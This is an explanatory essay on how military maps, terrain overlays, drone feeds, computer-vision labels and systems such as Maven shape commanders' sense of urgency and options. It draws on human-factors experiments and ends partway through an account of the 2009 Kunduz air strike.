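# How military decision-support tools shape commanders' perceptions of urgency and available options

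## What stands between a commander and the battlefield?

A military decision-support tool is any map, display, alert, software or staff product that informs a commander's choice without making it. Older examples include a paper map with colored pins and an intelligence officer's morning briefing. In the second half of the twentieth century, computers took over much of the work of collecting and displaying information. More recently, armed forces have added machine learning, which picks out objects in imagery, ranks them and, in the newest systems, drafts plans.

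Commanders above the level of a small unit rarely see the fighting themselves, so most of what they believe about it comes through decision-support tools. Perceived urgency and the option set directly affect what they do next. Perceived urgency is how soon a commander believes a decision is due. The option set is all the courses of action, or possible plans for carrying out a mission, that the commander considers, including waiting or doing nothing. A tool can change either one even when everything on the screen is accurate.

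### From sensor to decision

A hypothetical example shows how much happens between the battlefield and the commander. A drone flies over a wooded valley, and its camera records a truck under the trees with a smaller vehicle beside it. Forty minutes later, a brigade commander has to decide whether to shell the spot.

The first selection happens before takeoff, when someone chooses which valley the drone will film. An analyst or a computer-vision model then has to spot a truck in hours of video. Whatever they miss stays in the recording, and often nobody looks again. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed any of their footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

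The truck may also have shown up as a radar return and a radio signal. Software tries to combine the three. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define this process, data fusion, as filtering raw information from different sources and grouping it before users see it. If the signals match closely enough, the software opens a track, a running record of one detected object with its position, movement and label. If the radar and the camera place the truck 200 meters apart, the track shows only one position and not the discrepancy. Fusion can also mistakenly combine two vehicles into one track or create two tracks for one vehicle.

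A model then labels the object. It might score the object at 0.7 for a rocket launcher and 0.3 for a cargo truck, but the label reads only "rocket launcher". On the common operational picture, a shared map display of friendly, enemy and unknown forces, the object appears as a red diamond. The diamond looks the same whether the sighting is one minute old or forty, unless the designers added a mark for age. The smaller vehicle matched nothing the model could recognize, so it has no symbol. The next valley has no symbols either, and a commander can't tell from the map alone whether the valley is free of enemy forces or no sensor covered it.

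People handle most of the remaining steps. The staff are the officers who gather information, prepare plans and advise the commander. One of them compares the diamond with other reports and writes that the enemy is bringing up rocket artillery, probably to fire tonight. The officer has added a purpose and a time that no sensor recorded. Whether this assessment goes straight to the commander depends partly on the "commander's critical information requirements", a list of what the commander needs to know to make decisions. Under the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a US Army handbook, the staff works out the first version of that list, so the officers who use it to filter reports have also helped to write it.

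Planners turn the assessment into courses of action: shell the spot now, send a second drone first, or pull nearby troops out of range. They discard any plan that fails a test of time, space or resources before the commander hears of it. Waiting may not be on the list, since nobody has to prepare anything for it. The staff then briefs the commander in a few minutes with a handful of slides, usually including a recommendation, and the commander chooses. The commander knows about a rocket launcher, a likely time of attack and three plans, but not about the 0.3, the 200 meters, the age of the sighting or the second vehicle.

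Real headquarters are less orderly than this. Commanders ask questions, open the video themselves or overrule the staff. Their questions also affect where the next drone goes, so what they saw yesterday partly determines what they can see today. None of the losses above is a mistake in itself, because a commander who received every frame, score and grid reference could not decide in time.

### Four kinds of tool

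Maps and shared pictures show where forces are in relation to each other and to the ground. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes one US Army example, the Battlespace Visualization and Interaction platform, which lets people in different places plan on the same picture in two or three dimensions and from any viewpoint. A map covers a wide area but reduces each thing in it to a symbol.

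A sensor feed is a stream of raw or processed data from a camera, radar or other sensor. It shows the detail and movement that symbols leave out, but only for the area the sensor covers.

Alerts and threat rankings steer attention. An alert highlights one item and a ranking orders many, so both apply a judgment about importance that someone built into the software beforehand. Alerts work only when there are few enough of them. Cummings and her coauthors recount that hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators coped by settling on wrong explanations and ignoring readings that did not fit.

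Course-of-action generators produce plans. The oldest kind is a group of staff officers. Software now does part of the job. The Army's Automated Planning Framework, another example from Kase and her coauthors' survey, helps a staff build a digital plan and then compares planned with actual progress.

Designers also have to decide how far each of these tools should go toward recommending a response. A status display describes the situation, such as "unidentified aircraft, 30 kilometers, descending", and leaves the response to the user. A command display tells the user what to do, such as "engage". This saves the user time working out a response, but it also gives them less information for noticing that the instruction is wrong. Many military displays fall between the two, such as a list of possible strikes with the software's recommendation at the top.

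### Awareness and urgency

The usual measure of such displays is situation awareness, which means noticing what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A tool can improve one of these and worsen another. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave operators detailed data on missiles and missions with little filtering. The other presented the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the possible solutions. Military users generally agreed that the detailed display required too much work, but they felt that the graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem fully. These results are preliminary and record users' opinions, so they don't show whether these problems hurt performance.

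The real deadline and perceived urgency are easy to confuse. The real deadline is the moment after which an action no longer works, for example because the missile has hit or the convoy has crossed the bridge. Perceived urgency is the commander's belief about when that moment will come, which can be too early or too late.

The Patriot, a US air-defense missile system, offers a stark case. When several Patriot batteries operated close together, false targets could appear on an operator's screen. In the system's automatic mode the operator had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire, which Cummings and colleagues judge too little to sort out false targets or to check friend from foe by other means. A false target has no real deadline, since nothing is coming. The operator got the same 15 seconds anyway. With a real missile inbound, a limit of that order might be a fair reflection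 of the time left. (In automatic mode Patriot goes past decision support, because it fires unless a person objects.)

### The Army's planning process

Where hours or days are available, US Army staffs produce options through the seven-step military decision-making process: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, then development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and finally the written order. To analyze the courses of action, the staff wargames each one, walking through it against likely enemy moves. Kase and colleagues put the full process at days or weeks and list its slowness and rigid assumptions among its limits. Under the Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook, the headquarters estimates the time available in the first step and allots a share to each later step, so an early guess about the deadline limits how many options anyone can work up. Once fighting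 begins, smaller teams keep repeating the process, and the US Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (large-scale combat operations) treats any plan as interim and open to revision.

### The Maven Smart System

The main current example of an AI decision-support tool is the Maven Smart System, a US military software platform that puts all four kinds of tool on one screen. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place and still builds the platform.

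Maven gathers drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports, troop records and supply data onto a shared map. The version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has since grown. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around possible targets, and people can confirm or correct the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a boxed target and compares the aircraft or weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result.

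Newer functions use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said these models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude, and CSIS could not say which model would replace it. Testing Maven's advice with one model may therefore reveal little about its advice with the next.

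Before Maven, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that they spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Other officials also describe a clutter of systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them.

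Adoption of Maven has been fast. In May 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, each the top US headquarters for a region or function. A year later it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. According to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. The war with Iran, in which US forces relied heavily on Maven, took place between those two dates. NATO allies also use the system.

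On October 1, 2026, the Marine Corps opened Maven to authorized personnel at every level, on unclassified, secret and top secret networks (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Marines already file routine situation reports through it, and about 5,500 of them used it in a single month that summer, by the Corps' own count (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Its uses have spread beyond targeting to logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a short news article on remarks about Maven by Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

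Mazol did not say how often the 100,000 users log in. Few of them can be commanders, because no force has anywhere near that many. Most must be analysts, planners and clerks, so Maven probably reaches commanders mainly through what their staffs find in it and choose to pass on.

### Compared with what?

In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Every tool must therefore select what to show, and commanders have always had a filtered view of the battlefield. A tool should be judged by whether its selection helps or misleads commanders, compared with what they would have had without it.

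Whether a tool informs or misleads a commander can depend on what it is compared with. In the invented valley, the alternative to the computer-vision model might be an experienced analyst who spots both vehicles and doubts that the truck is a launcher. Compared with that analyst, the model misleads the commander. But if nobody would otherwise have watched the video, the model has found a truck that the brigade would have missed.

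CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out in a study of AI decision-support systems that sensor placement and enemy deception both skew the data these systems receive, and that no system can remove the uncertainty from questions like what the enemy will do next. It also urges commanders to treat the people and the machine as a single system. Tired officers who approve an accurate ranking unread could make worse decisions than officers who check a mediocre one. Approving it unread is an instance of automation bias, which means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants.

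Published claims about Maven rarely meet this standard. CSIS writes that the system can speed up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigor or the quality of judgment. Its evidence covers speed, the number of targets struck and the number of staff needed. This is good evidence that Maven saves labor, but CSIS does not compare the decisions commanders made with Maven to those they would have made with the older systems.

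## How do maps and terrain displays change what a commander notices and thinks possible?

A military map combines measurements of hills and rivers with judgments added by staff officers and software, such as enemy positions, boundaries between units and shading for ground that vehicles can't cross. All of it looks equally reliable, and a commander who doubts an enemy symbol may never think to question the shading.

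A map's scale limits what it can show a commander. At 1:50,000, a standard scale for military maps, a unit symbol 5 millimeters wide covers 250 meters of ground, enough to hide a bridge. Mapmakers leave farm tracks and footbridges off smaller-scale maps, and planners are unlikely to suggest a route that isn't drawn.

Map symbols use shape and color to show what each thing is, usually a red diamond for an enemy and a blue rectangle for a friendly unit. One symbol can stand for a single truck or a whole regiment. For *Use and Management of Digital Information by Army Aviation Battalion Battle Staff*, Howse and Cross (1999) observed a student staff using digital maps in a five-day simulated operation. They found regimental icons inadequate in some situations and recommended letting the staff break them down into companies. Without that breakdown, a regiment spread along a valley may look like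 one threat in one place. Howse and Cross also found that the symbols for boundaries and other control measures often hid map detail, and that opening a menu could cover the map.

Boundaries mark where one unit's responsibility ends and its neighbor's begins. A commander normally has to coordinate with the neighbor before moving or firing across one, which helps keep friendly units from shooting each other. It also means the commander may not consider a good firing position just over the line.

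### Overlays that remove routes

US Army staffs commonly sort ground into unrestricted (passable), restricted (slow) and severely restricted (close to impassable), and draw the result as a transparent overlay on the map. A formation can still cross severely restricted ground, but it would need help, such as a bridge or a cleared lane.

Suppose a brigade has to reach a town on the far side of a marsh. Software combines slope, soil and vegetation data and shades the marsh as impassable. The planners put this shading on the map before they sketch any courses of action, so all three of their plans follow the roads around the marsh. The commander can ask why the second plan leaves a flank exposed, but isn't given a route through the marsh to consider, because nobody proposed one.

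Shading that marks a marsh as impassable on a map overlay may be right for tanks in April but wrong for infantry in August. It also doesn't show that engineers might be able to bridge the worst stretch in three hours. The overlay affects what the staff expects of the enemy too, since officers who believe nobody can cross the marsh have little reason to watch it.

The overlay is still meant to remove routes, since a staff with six hours to plan shouldn't spend two of them planning a tank route through a swamp. The risk increases when software uses the overlay to plan routes. Kase and colleagues describe Simple Yeho, an Army research testbed that combines layers for elevation, obstacles, foliage, roads and towns with routes suggested by AI. If software of this kind treats the obstacle layer as fixed, one outdated marsh marking will remove every route through that area, and the user will see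 only the routes that remain.

A staff could label each shaded area with the vehicle type, season and date its shading is based on, or replace the color with an estimate of the hours needed to cross the area. Both changes seem easy to make, but none of the experiments below tested them.

### Empty ground and old symbols

An empty area on a map may mean that sensors found nothing there or that none has looked recently. Another map layer can help by shading each area according to how recently a sensor covered it. The shading can still mislead, because a radar that detects moving vehicles can sweep a valley and miss a parked one.

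Symbols have a related problem with age. Suppose a drone saw an enemy vehicle ten minutes ago, and the vehicle can travel at 30 kilometers per hour. The farthest it can have gone is

30 km/h × 10/60 h = 5 km.

A vehicle that was last seen ten minutes ago and can travel at 30 kilometers per hour may now be anywhere within 5 kilometers of that position, an area of about 79 square kilometers. On a 1:50,000 map, this circle would be 20 centimeters across, but the map shows only a sharp symbol about 5 millimeters wide where the vehicle used to be. The area grows with the square of the time, so after twenty minutes it is about 314 square kilometers.

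The circle marks the farthest the vehicle could have gone. The vehicle may not have moved, and if it has to stay on a single road, it must be somewhere along 10 kilometers of that road. Terrain data can shrink the area a great deal if it is correct.

An outdated map symbol can make a situation seem more or less urgent than it is. Suppose a symbol shows where a vehicle was seen ten minutes ago, 5 kilometers from a bridge. A commander who takes this as the vehicle's current position might think it needs ten minutes to reach the bridge. But it may have already arrived, or it may have driven the other way and now be 10 kilometers from the bridge, twenty minutes away.

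Howse and Cross saw a need to better manage the sources and age of icons. They recommended changing a threat icon's color, shape or brightness as the intelligence behind it ages, marking whether the threat is active or destroyed, and clearing out information from earlier missions. Their evidence comes from observing one student staff, and it shows that these problems occur but not how often they lead to bad decisions. They thought future studies should train participants more thoroughly on the equipment.

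Fading older symbols also makes them easier to overlook, even though a half-hour-old sighting of a missile launcher may matter more than a fresh sighting of a truck.

Paper maps could also be unreliable. *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (St. John, Callan and colleagues, 2000) reports that Marine command posts often marked units with pushpins or sticky notes, which frequently fell off and might not be put back in the right place. Symbols on a digital map stay where the staff put them.

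### Does showing uncertainty help?

The same report notes that staffs leave out their doubts to keep their presentations clear. To see whether a map could restore some of this uncertainty, St. John and colleagues tested 28 Marine officers and senior noncommissioned officers on predictions of enemy movement.

Each Marine studied a map for five minutes. It showed a defensive battle with 9 friendly and 14 enemy units. The researchers then took the map away and asked the Marines to draw the enemy units on a blank version, first in their current positions and then where they would be in six hours. There were four versions of the study map:

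- The baseline map gave no future positions, so the Marines had to infer them.
- A second map described the future positions in text boxes.
- A third used dotted arrows for the most likely movements, with notches for two and four hours.
- A fourth drew a "blob" around each unit, meaning that it could be anywhere inside the outline in six hours.

Marines whose maps used arrows recalled the direction of movement better than those with text or the baseline map. Marines with blobs recalled it better than those with text, but their advantage over the baseline was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Arrows also led to better recall of distance than text did. No version significantly improved recall of the exact future position, partly because a Marine who misplaced a unit at the start would also misplace its destination.

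This evidence is modest. The researchers call the study exploratory and chose a lenient statistical test. They also appear to have counted several enemy units per Marine as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than a sample of 28 people justifies. The experiment measured memory, but the baseline group had to work out an answer that the others only had to remember.

The arrows performed best but also conveyed the least uncertainty. An arrow shows the most likely movement, while a blob shows a range of possibilities. A commander who remembers the arrow well may have learned the staff's best guess but not the alternatives, which is close to the problem the researchers set out to solve.

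The added graphics didn't seem to clutter the map enough to harm recall. The four groups didn't differ significantly in how well they remembered the type, size and current position of enemy units, though a study this small could miss a moderate effect. A map with blobs around a hundred units would also be much harder to read than one with fourteen.

Displaying uncertainty may also delay decisions. In a second experiment, Marines read short tactical problems and chose among three plans. The enemy's strength and position were more uncertain in some versions than in others, and in one problem an approaching unit was shown with only a question mark for its size and composition. Less experienced Marines were more likely to wait when uncertainty was high, while those with substantial command-post experience chose much the same way regardless. Waiting is the right choice only if a better report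 will arrive before the real deadline. A display of uncertainty therefore probably needs to show when the next report is due, or it may encourage inexperienced officers to wait for information that won't arrive in time.

### Why people prefer realistic displays

Smallman and St. John (2005) argue in *Naive Realism* that users often can't tell which displays serve them best, so designers can't simply ask them. Naive realism is their term for misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. It rests on the feeling that seeing is easy, accurate and complete. But the brain samples only a little of a scene and fills in the rest with assumptions, so people viewing a lifelike display are prone to the same errors as in ordinary vision.

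Research for the US Navy compared small, realistic 3D models of ships and aircraft with standard military symbols. Users preferred the models and expected to do better with them, but they identified the symbols better in tests of naming, memory and visual search. One reason is that realistic models look as alike as the real aircraft do, whereas designers can make symbols distinct. 3D models can also make it hard to tell heading from descent. An aircraft flying level to the southeast can appear to be flying the same way as one descending toward the east.

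Smallman, St. John and Cowen (2002), in *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control*, found models of aircraft and ships better than symbols for showing heading and for telling the two types of craft apart. They then designed "symbicons", which put a standard symbol inside a simplified outline of the craft. In a search test, symbicons were at least as good as the better of the two older designs on identity, allegiance, heading and category.

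Showing events in real time causes a similar problem. A live map shows each change as it happens, so users assume they will notice it. Smallman and St. John found that people watching a busy display could detect changes only at close to chance level. They built a tool called CHEX that automatically detects important changes and lists them in a table beside the map. It cut response times by as much as 80 percent and eliminated missed changes. They also tested a high-speed replay of recent events, which was worse than no tool because people missed new changes while watching old ones. Many participants and colleagues had expected the replay to help. A list of changes should therefore be more useful than a replay to a commander returning from a briefing.

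The same researchers proposed the theory, designed CHEX and ran the tests, so outside replication would be valuable. Users may also have sensible reasons to want realism. Smallman and St. John acknowledge that users may fear designers will strip out something they need, and the military users in Cummings and colleagues' missile study made that complaint about a simplified display.

Experience can at least partly correct the preference for realistic displays. In a second paper, *Naïve Realism*, Smallman and Cook (2011) asked people to lay and judge concealed routes across terrain. Participants generally thought they needed more realism than they did, and a less detailed display made it easier to see the overall layout and find a well-hidden route. People with high spatial ability adjusted their expectations just from doing the task, but those with low spatial ability needed explicit feedback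 on how they had done. Asking officers which display they like after a short demonstration is therefore a poor way to choose one.

### Flat maps and 3D terrain

A 3D terrain view uses shading and perspective to show the ground at an angle on a flat screen. It makes the shape of a hill obvious but distorts distances. People underestimate how quickly perspective shrinks depth, so they underestimate distances into the scene, especially toward the back. An enemy column on the far ridge may then look closer, and so more urgent, than it is.

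*Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain* (St. John, Oonk and Cowen, 2000) reports three experiments on when each view helps. All three used 7-by-9-mile pieces of real terrain. Participants saw the ground as a flat map with colored contour lines, as a shaded 3D view from 45 degrees, or as a shaded view from straight above.

The first experiment had 18 participants imagine standing in the middle of the map and facing one corner, then pick the matching ground-level picture from four. They were faster with both shaded views than with the contour map. In the second, 27 students judged whether someone at point A could see point B. They were again faster with the 45-degree shaded view than with the contour map, with no significant difference in accuracy. In the third, 27 staff at a military research center judged which of two points was higher. They were clearly more accurate with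 the contour map than with either shaded view, because they only had to compare the colors of the nearest contour lines.

3D helped people grasp the shape of the ground, and the flat map helped them make precise comparisons. In the first experiment, the shaded view from above did about as well as the angled view, which suggests much of the benefit comes from the shading. If so, a designer could add shading to an ordinary map and keep its accurate horizontal distances. But the participants were students and civilians, and the effects were smaller than those the team had found earlier with simple blocks.

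A later series of experiments combined these skills in a task closer to military work. Participants had to place a chain of radio antennas across terrain without exposing any of them to the enemy's view. Smallman and colleagues report that people did better with the flat map, probably because they spent most of their time on exact placement. But people were much faster with the 3D view when choosing the most promising of three routes already drawn on the terrain.

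This second result is directly relevant to which options a planner notices. A planner looking at contour lines may take longer to see that a canyon offers a hidden approach, and under time pressure may never see it. With only the 3D view, the planner may find the canyon but misjudge whether a particular stretch is out of sight. The researchers recommend starting with 3D to understand the ground, then switching to a flat map for exact work. Participants did best with both views side by side, but the gain was small, perhaps because they had to find their place again each time they looked from one to the other.

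### Mixed reality

Mixed-reality displays, which place virtual terrain in the user's surroundings through a headset or similar device, take realism further. Kase and colleagues, who favor these displays, argue that a picture of the battlespace should be "as accurate and realistic as technologically possible" while remaining understandable. They give the example of a 3D view of friendly and enemy early-warning aircraft above the terrain, which lets a planner quickly review possible lines of sight.

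That example is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which 3D helped with rough checks of what blocks the view. The wider argument for maximum realism fits those experiments poorly, and Kase and colleagues support it with reasoning and prototypes rather than a comparison of users' performance. *Visual Displays and Cognitive Tunneling* also reports that previous research suggested immersive views lead people to concentrate on some parts of a display and neglect the rest, with worse situation awareness than an outside view of the same information. The paper attributes this mainly to a failure to combine information from the immersive display's two views. A commander viewing a virtual valley from the inside might understand it very well but miss what is happening in the next one.

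### A redesigned Army interface

Commanders look for more than terrain on a command screen. In *Raptor*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Hall (2009) tested a redesigned interface for Army battalion commanders. The interface, RAPTOR, showed fuel, ammunition, vehicles and the balance of forces as graphics, and the icons of friendly units changed color with their condition. Hall compared it with an imitation of FBCB2, the Army's digital map and messaging system at the time, which presented much of its data as text. To find a battalion's fuel level in the imitation, a user had to open a menu, read a separate report for each company and combine the numbers. The report windows also covered part of the map.

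Eight volunteers used each interface. Each ran two 25-minute simulations, an attack in the desert and a raid in a town. Each simulation paused three times for a 22-item situation report, and participants also had to report four critical events as they happened.

| Average result | RAPTOR | FBCB2-like interface |
|---|---|---|
| Situation report, items correct out of 22 | 21.5 | 11.9 |
| Time to complete the report | 198 seconds | 363 seconds |
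| Critical events reported correctly, out of 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Time to report a critical event | 38 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 7 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Times participants consulted the paper order, per simulation | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| Time to choose a course of action | 81 seconds | 94 seconds |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the last. The gains in awareness are very large for a change of display, even with so few participants. The five-minute limit on collecting information for each report probably explains some of the gap in accuracy, since it would have hurt the slower group more. RAPTOR also displayed some information, such as the force ratio, that the other group had to look up or work out from the paper order. That is a benefit of the design, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the graphics and how much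 from having everything in one place.

The last row matters most for command decisions. Hall's participants knew far more about the battle with RAPTOR, yet they didn't choose a course of action significantly faster. The choice required little judgment because the order already listed three plans and gave a rule for picking one. In the attack, for example, the choice depended on which team first broke through the enemy's obstacles. Participants couldn't add a fourth plan, so the experiment can't show whether a clearer display would lead a commander to consider more options.

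## How do live sensor feeds change what seems to be happening?

Live video can show within seconds that a map symbol is outdated or wrong. But watching it feels like seeing the scene in person, so viewers may not ask what lies outside the frame or whether they have understood what is in it.

### A narrow view

A drone operator has to choose between seeing a wide area and seeing detail. For a camera looking straight down from a height *h* with a viewing angle θ, the strip of ground in the picture has a width of

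w = 2h × tan(θ/2).

From 5 kilometers up, a camera with a 20-degree field of view covers a strip about 1,760 meters wide. Zooming in to 2 degrees cuts that to about 175 meters. If the image is 1,280 pixels across, each pixel covers 1.4 meters of ground in the wide view and 14 centimeters in the narrow one. A person's shoulders, roughly half a meter across, span less than one pixel in the wide view and three or four in the narrow one. The operator has to zoom in to see people at all, and then loses sight of 99 percent of the original area.

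The area outside the frame often contains what a viewer needs to judge whether something is unusual. Three vehicles driving close together before dawn may look like a military convoy, but they would look less suspicious if the picture also showed forty other vehicles using the same road that hour. A man running toward a building might be attacking it or running from something just out of view.

The earlier research on immersive terrain displays suggested that people neglect whatever a close-up view leaves out, but it didn't test drone video. A second camera with a wide view would restore some of the missing context if someone were assigned to watch it.

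### From footage to story

People watching a live video feed tend to link one scene to the next. A feed might show a man leaving a house, collecting a bag, stopping at an office and helping load containers into a car. These scenes could be part of an ordinary working day, but they look like preparations for an attack if an intelligence report has already described the man as a suspected bomber.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. Some arithmetic shows how it can build up over hours of watching. Suppose the odds that a driver is an attacker start at 1 to 20. Over eight hours, analysts note eight actions, each of them as common among aid workers as among attackers. These actions are not evidence either way, so the odds should still be 1 to 20. But if the analysts ask only whether each action fits an attack, they might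 treat each one as 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker. The odds then become

1/20 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 1.28,

or a probability of about 56 percent. The analysts now think the driver is probably an attacker, and another eight hours of the same would make them nearly certain.

To avoid this, they would need to ask how often an innocent person does the same thing. Someone who joins late and hasn't heard the label may find that easier than people who have watched all day.

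### One source on several screens

A headquarters might have drone video on one screen, a map on the second and a chat window on the third, all showing an armed group at a farm. If an analyst typed the chat message after watching the video, and another officer placed the map symbol after reading the message, all three screens depend on that analyst's interpretation of one video.

If three observers are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together less than 1 percent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If two of them copy the third, all three will be wrong 20 percent of the time. A commander can't tell these situations apart unless each report shows where its information came from.

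People can produce the same false agreement without any screens. Cummings and colleagues describe how two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board, after mistaking them for Iraqi helicopters. The lead pilot seemed to have support from two other sources. The second pilot backed up his identification despite being unsure of it, and the crew of a radar plane told the fighters there should be no flights in the area, even though it had earlier given the helicopters permission to enter.

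Conflicting data can make a task feel more rushed. Ockerman, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring Cognitive Aspects of Command and Control*, summarize a 2007 study at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in which six people, each with a different role, worked as a team in a simulated long-range strike. The researchers varied how consistent, timely and relevant the data were. When the data were less consistent, participants rated the task as more mentally demanding and more rushed. Decisions were more accurate when the data were both consistent and timely.

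The study tentatively suggests that contradictory reports can make people feel short of time, but it tested only one team of six, did not test video, and produced results that the laboratory calls preliminary. If that is right, a commander whose screens all repeat one source may feel calmer than one whose sources disagree, even though the calmer commander has less information.

### Senior officers and live video

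A headquarters can send a live feed to a general as easily as to a lieutenant, so a senior officer who would once have read about a small action afterward can now watch it, ask for a closer look and decide whether to attack.

*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a U.S. Department of Defense study of operations in Afghanistan, found that military leaders could become increasingly involved in tactical control. This had changed how the chain of command worked, with "crossed lines and collapsed processes". The study links the change to leaders' efforts to manage the effects of civilian casualties. Live video may have made their involvement easier, but the study doesn't show that video caused it.

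Senior officers can bring better intelligence and legal advice, and they have the authority to stop a strike. But they see the same narrow picture as everyone else, and often know the area less well. Close attention to one vehicle may also make striking it or letting it go seem like the only options. Commanders may not think of sending a patrol or closing a road further on, because neither the patrol nor the road is in the picture.

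### Boxes, labels and confidence scores

Computer-vision models, like those in Maven, can draw boxes around objects in the video and label them. Such a model typically gives each possible object in a frame a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software draws a box only where the score is above a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more real objects but produces more false alarms.

The boxes that a model draws around objects in the video can help, because the model isn't subject to fatigue and may detect a vehicle at the edge of the frame while the operator is watching the center. But a box also draws attention away from everything without one, and a label gives viewers an interpretation before they have formed their own.

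A confidence score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance that the label is correct only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the detections it scores at 0.7 are right. Developers check calibration on test images, and the result may not hold in a place with different vehicles, weather or camera angles.

It may also fail to carry over because of how rare the target is. Suppose a model correctly labels 90 percent of rocket launchers and mislabels 1 percent of cargo trucks as launchers:

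| | Launchers present | Trucks present | Correct "launcher" labels | Wrong "launcher" labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 99% |
| Area of operations | 10 | 2,000 | 9 | 20 | 31% |

The model distinguishes launchers from trucks equally well in both rows, but most of its "launcher" labels in the second row are wrong because there are many more trucks to mislabel.

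A label that stays on screen for a minute isn't strong evidence that the label is correct. At 30 frames per second, the model has detected the object 1,800 times, but every frame shows it from nearly the same angle, so one misleading shadow could affect them all. A high score also doesn't indicate intent. A model can correctly label an object as a person, with a score of 0.98, and the viewer still won't know whether that person is a fighter or a villager.

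In the three strikes described below, the main difficulty was telling fighters from villagers, and people supplied the crucial labels. In more recent operations in Somalia, Gaza and Iran, AI has helped find targets.

### Kunduz, September 2009

On September 3, 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometers from a German base. The insurgents brought in people from nearby villages to siphon fuel. The base commander, Colonel Georg Klein, ordered an air strike early the next morning.

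The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) gives a timeline. A surveillance aircraft found the tankers at about 12:15 a.m. Its video showed the tankers, several other vehicles and many people. Around 12:30, an informant reported that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that no civilians were present. The aircraft ran low on fuel and left at 12:48.

Klein's staff asked for another aircraft. The headquarters of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, would send one only if the Germans declared "troops in contact", meaning that their soldiers were in contact with insurgents. Klein declared this at about 1 a.m., although there was no such contact. According to a newspaper's account of a confidential ISAF report, cited by The Local, his air controller, on Klein's instructions, also knowingly told flight controllers that troops were in "immediate danger".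 *Neue Vorwürfe gegen deutschen Kommandeur*, a press report by Schmid and Zepelin, said that Klein answered a question about the type of contact with "visual contact".

Two US F-15s arrived at about 1:10. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to disperse the crowd, but Klein refused. The jets dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1:49.

The video could show that the informant was describing the right place, but not who the people were. Germany's federal prosecutor accepted that Taliban fighters and civilians dressed alike, so the pilots couldn't have told them apart by sight. Klein relied on the informant to identify them. One of his officers arranged at least seven calls to check what was happening and whether only insurgents were there. The prosecutor considered this evidence of care, and noted that the same informant had been reliable a few days earlier. But because the calls all went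 to one person, they could reveal a change at the sandbank but were unlikely to correct a mistake about who was there.

Klein also believed time was short. The Local's *Klein tells inquiry he ordered Kunduz air strike in a rush* (2010) reports that he told a parliamentary inquiry he didn't know how long the jets would be available. The tankers were still stuck. The real deadline was when the insurgents would free them or finish taking the fuel, and nobody at the base knew when that would be. Klein had some reason for concern, since there had been an intelligence warning of an attack on the base with vehicles full of explosives.

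German authorities reached different conclusions about the decision:

- The federal prosecutor closed the criminal investigation in 2010, finding that Klein had credibly believed only insurgents were present. In the prosecutor's view, further reconnaissance wasn't possible in time, and a warning could have defeated the legitimate aim of killing the fighters.
- A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2011 that Klein had made procedural mistakes and partly violated ISAF's rules, and that he should not have ordered the strike. It also found that he had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers. Deutsche Welle described the inquiry's results as inconclusive and politically divided.
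- In a 2016 compensation case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a finding that Klein could not have foreseen the presence of civilians.

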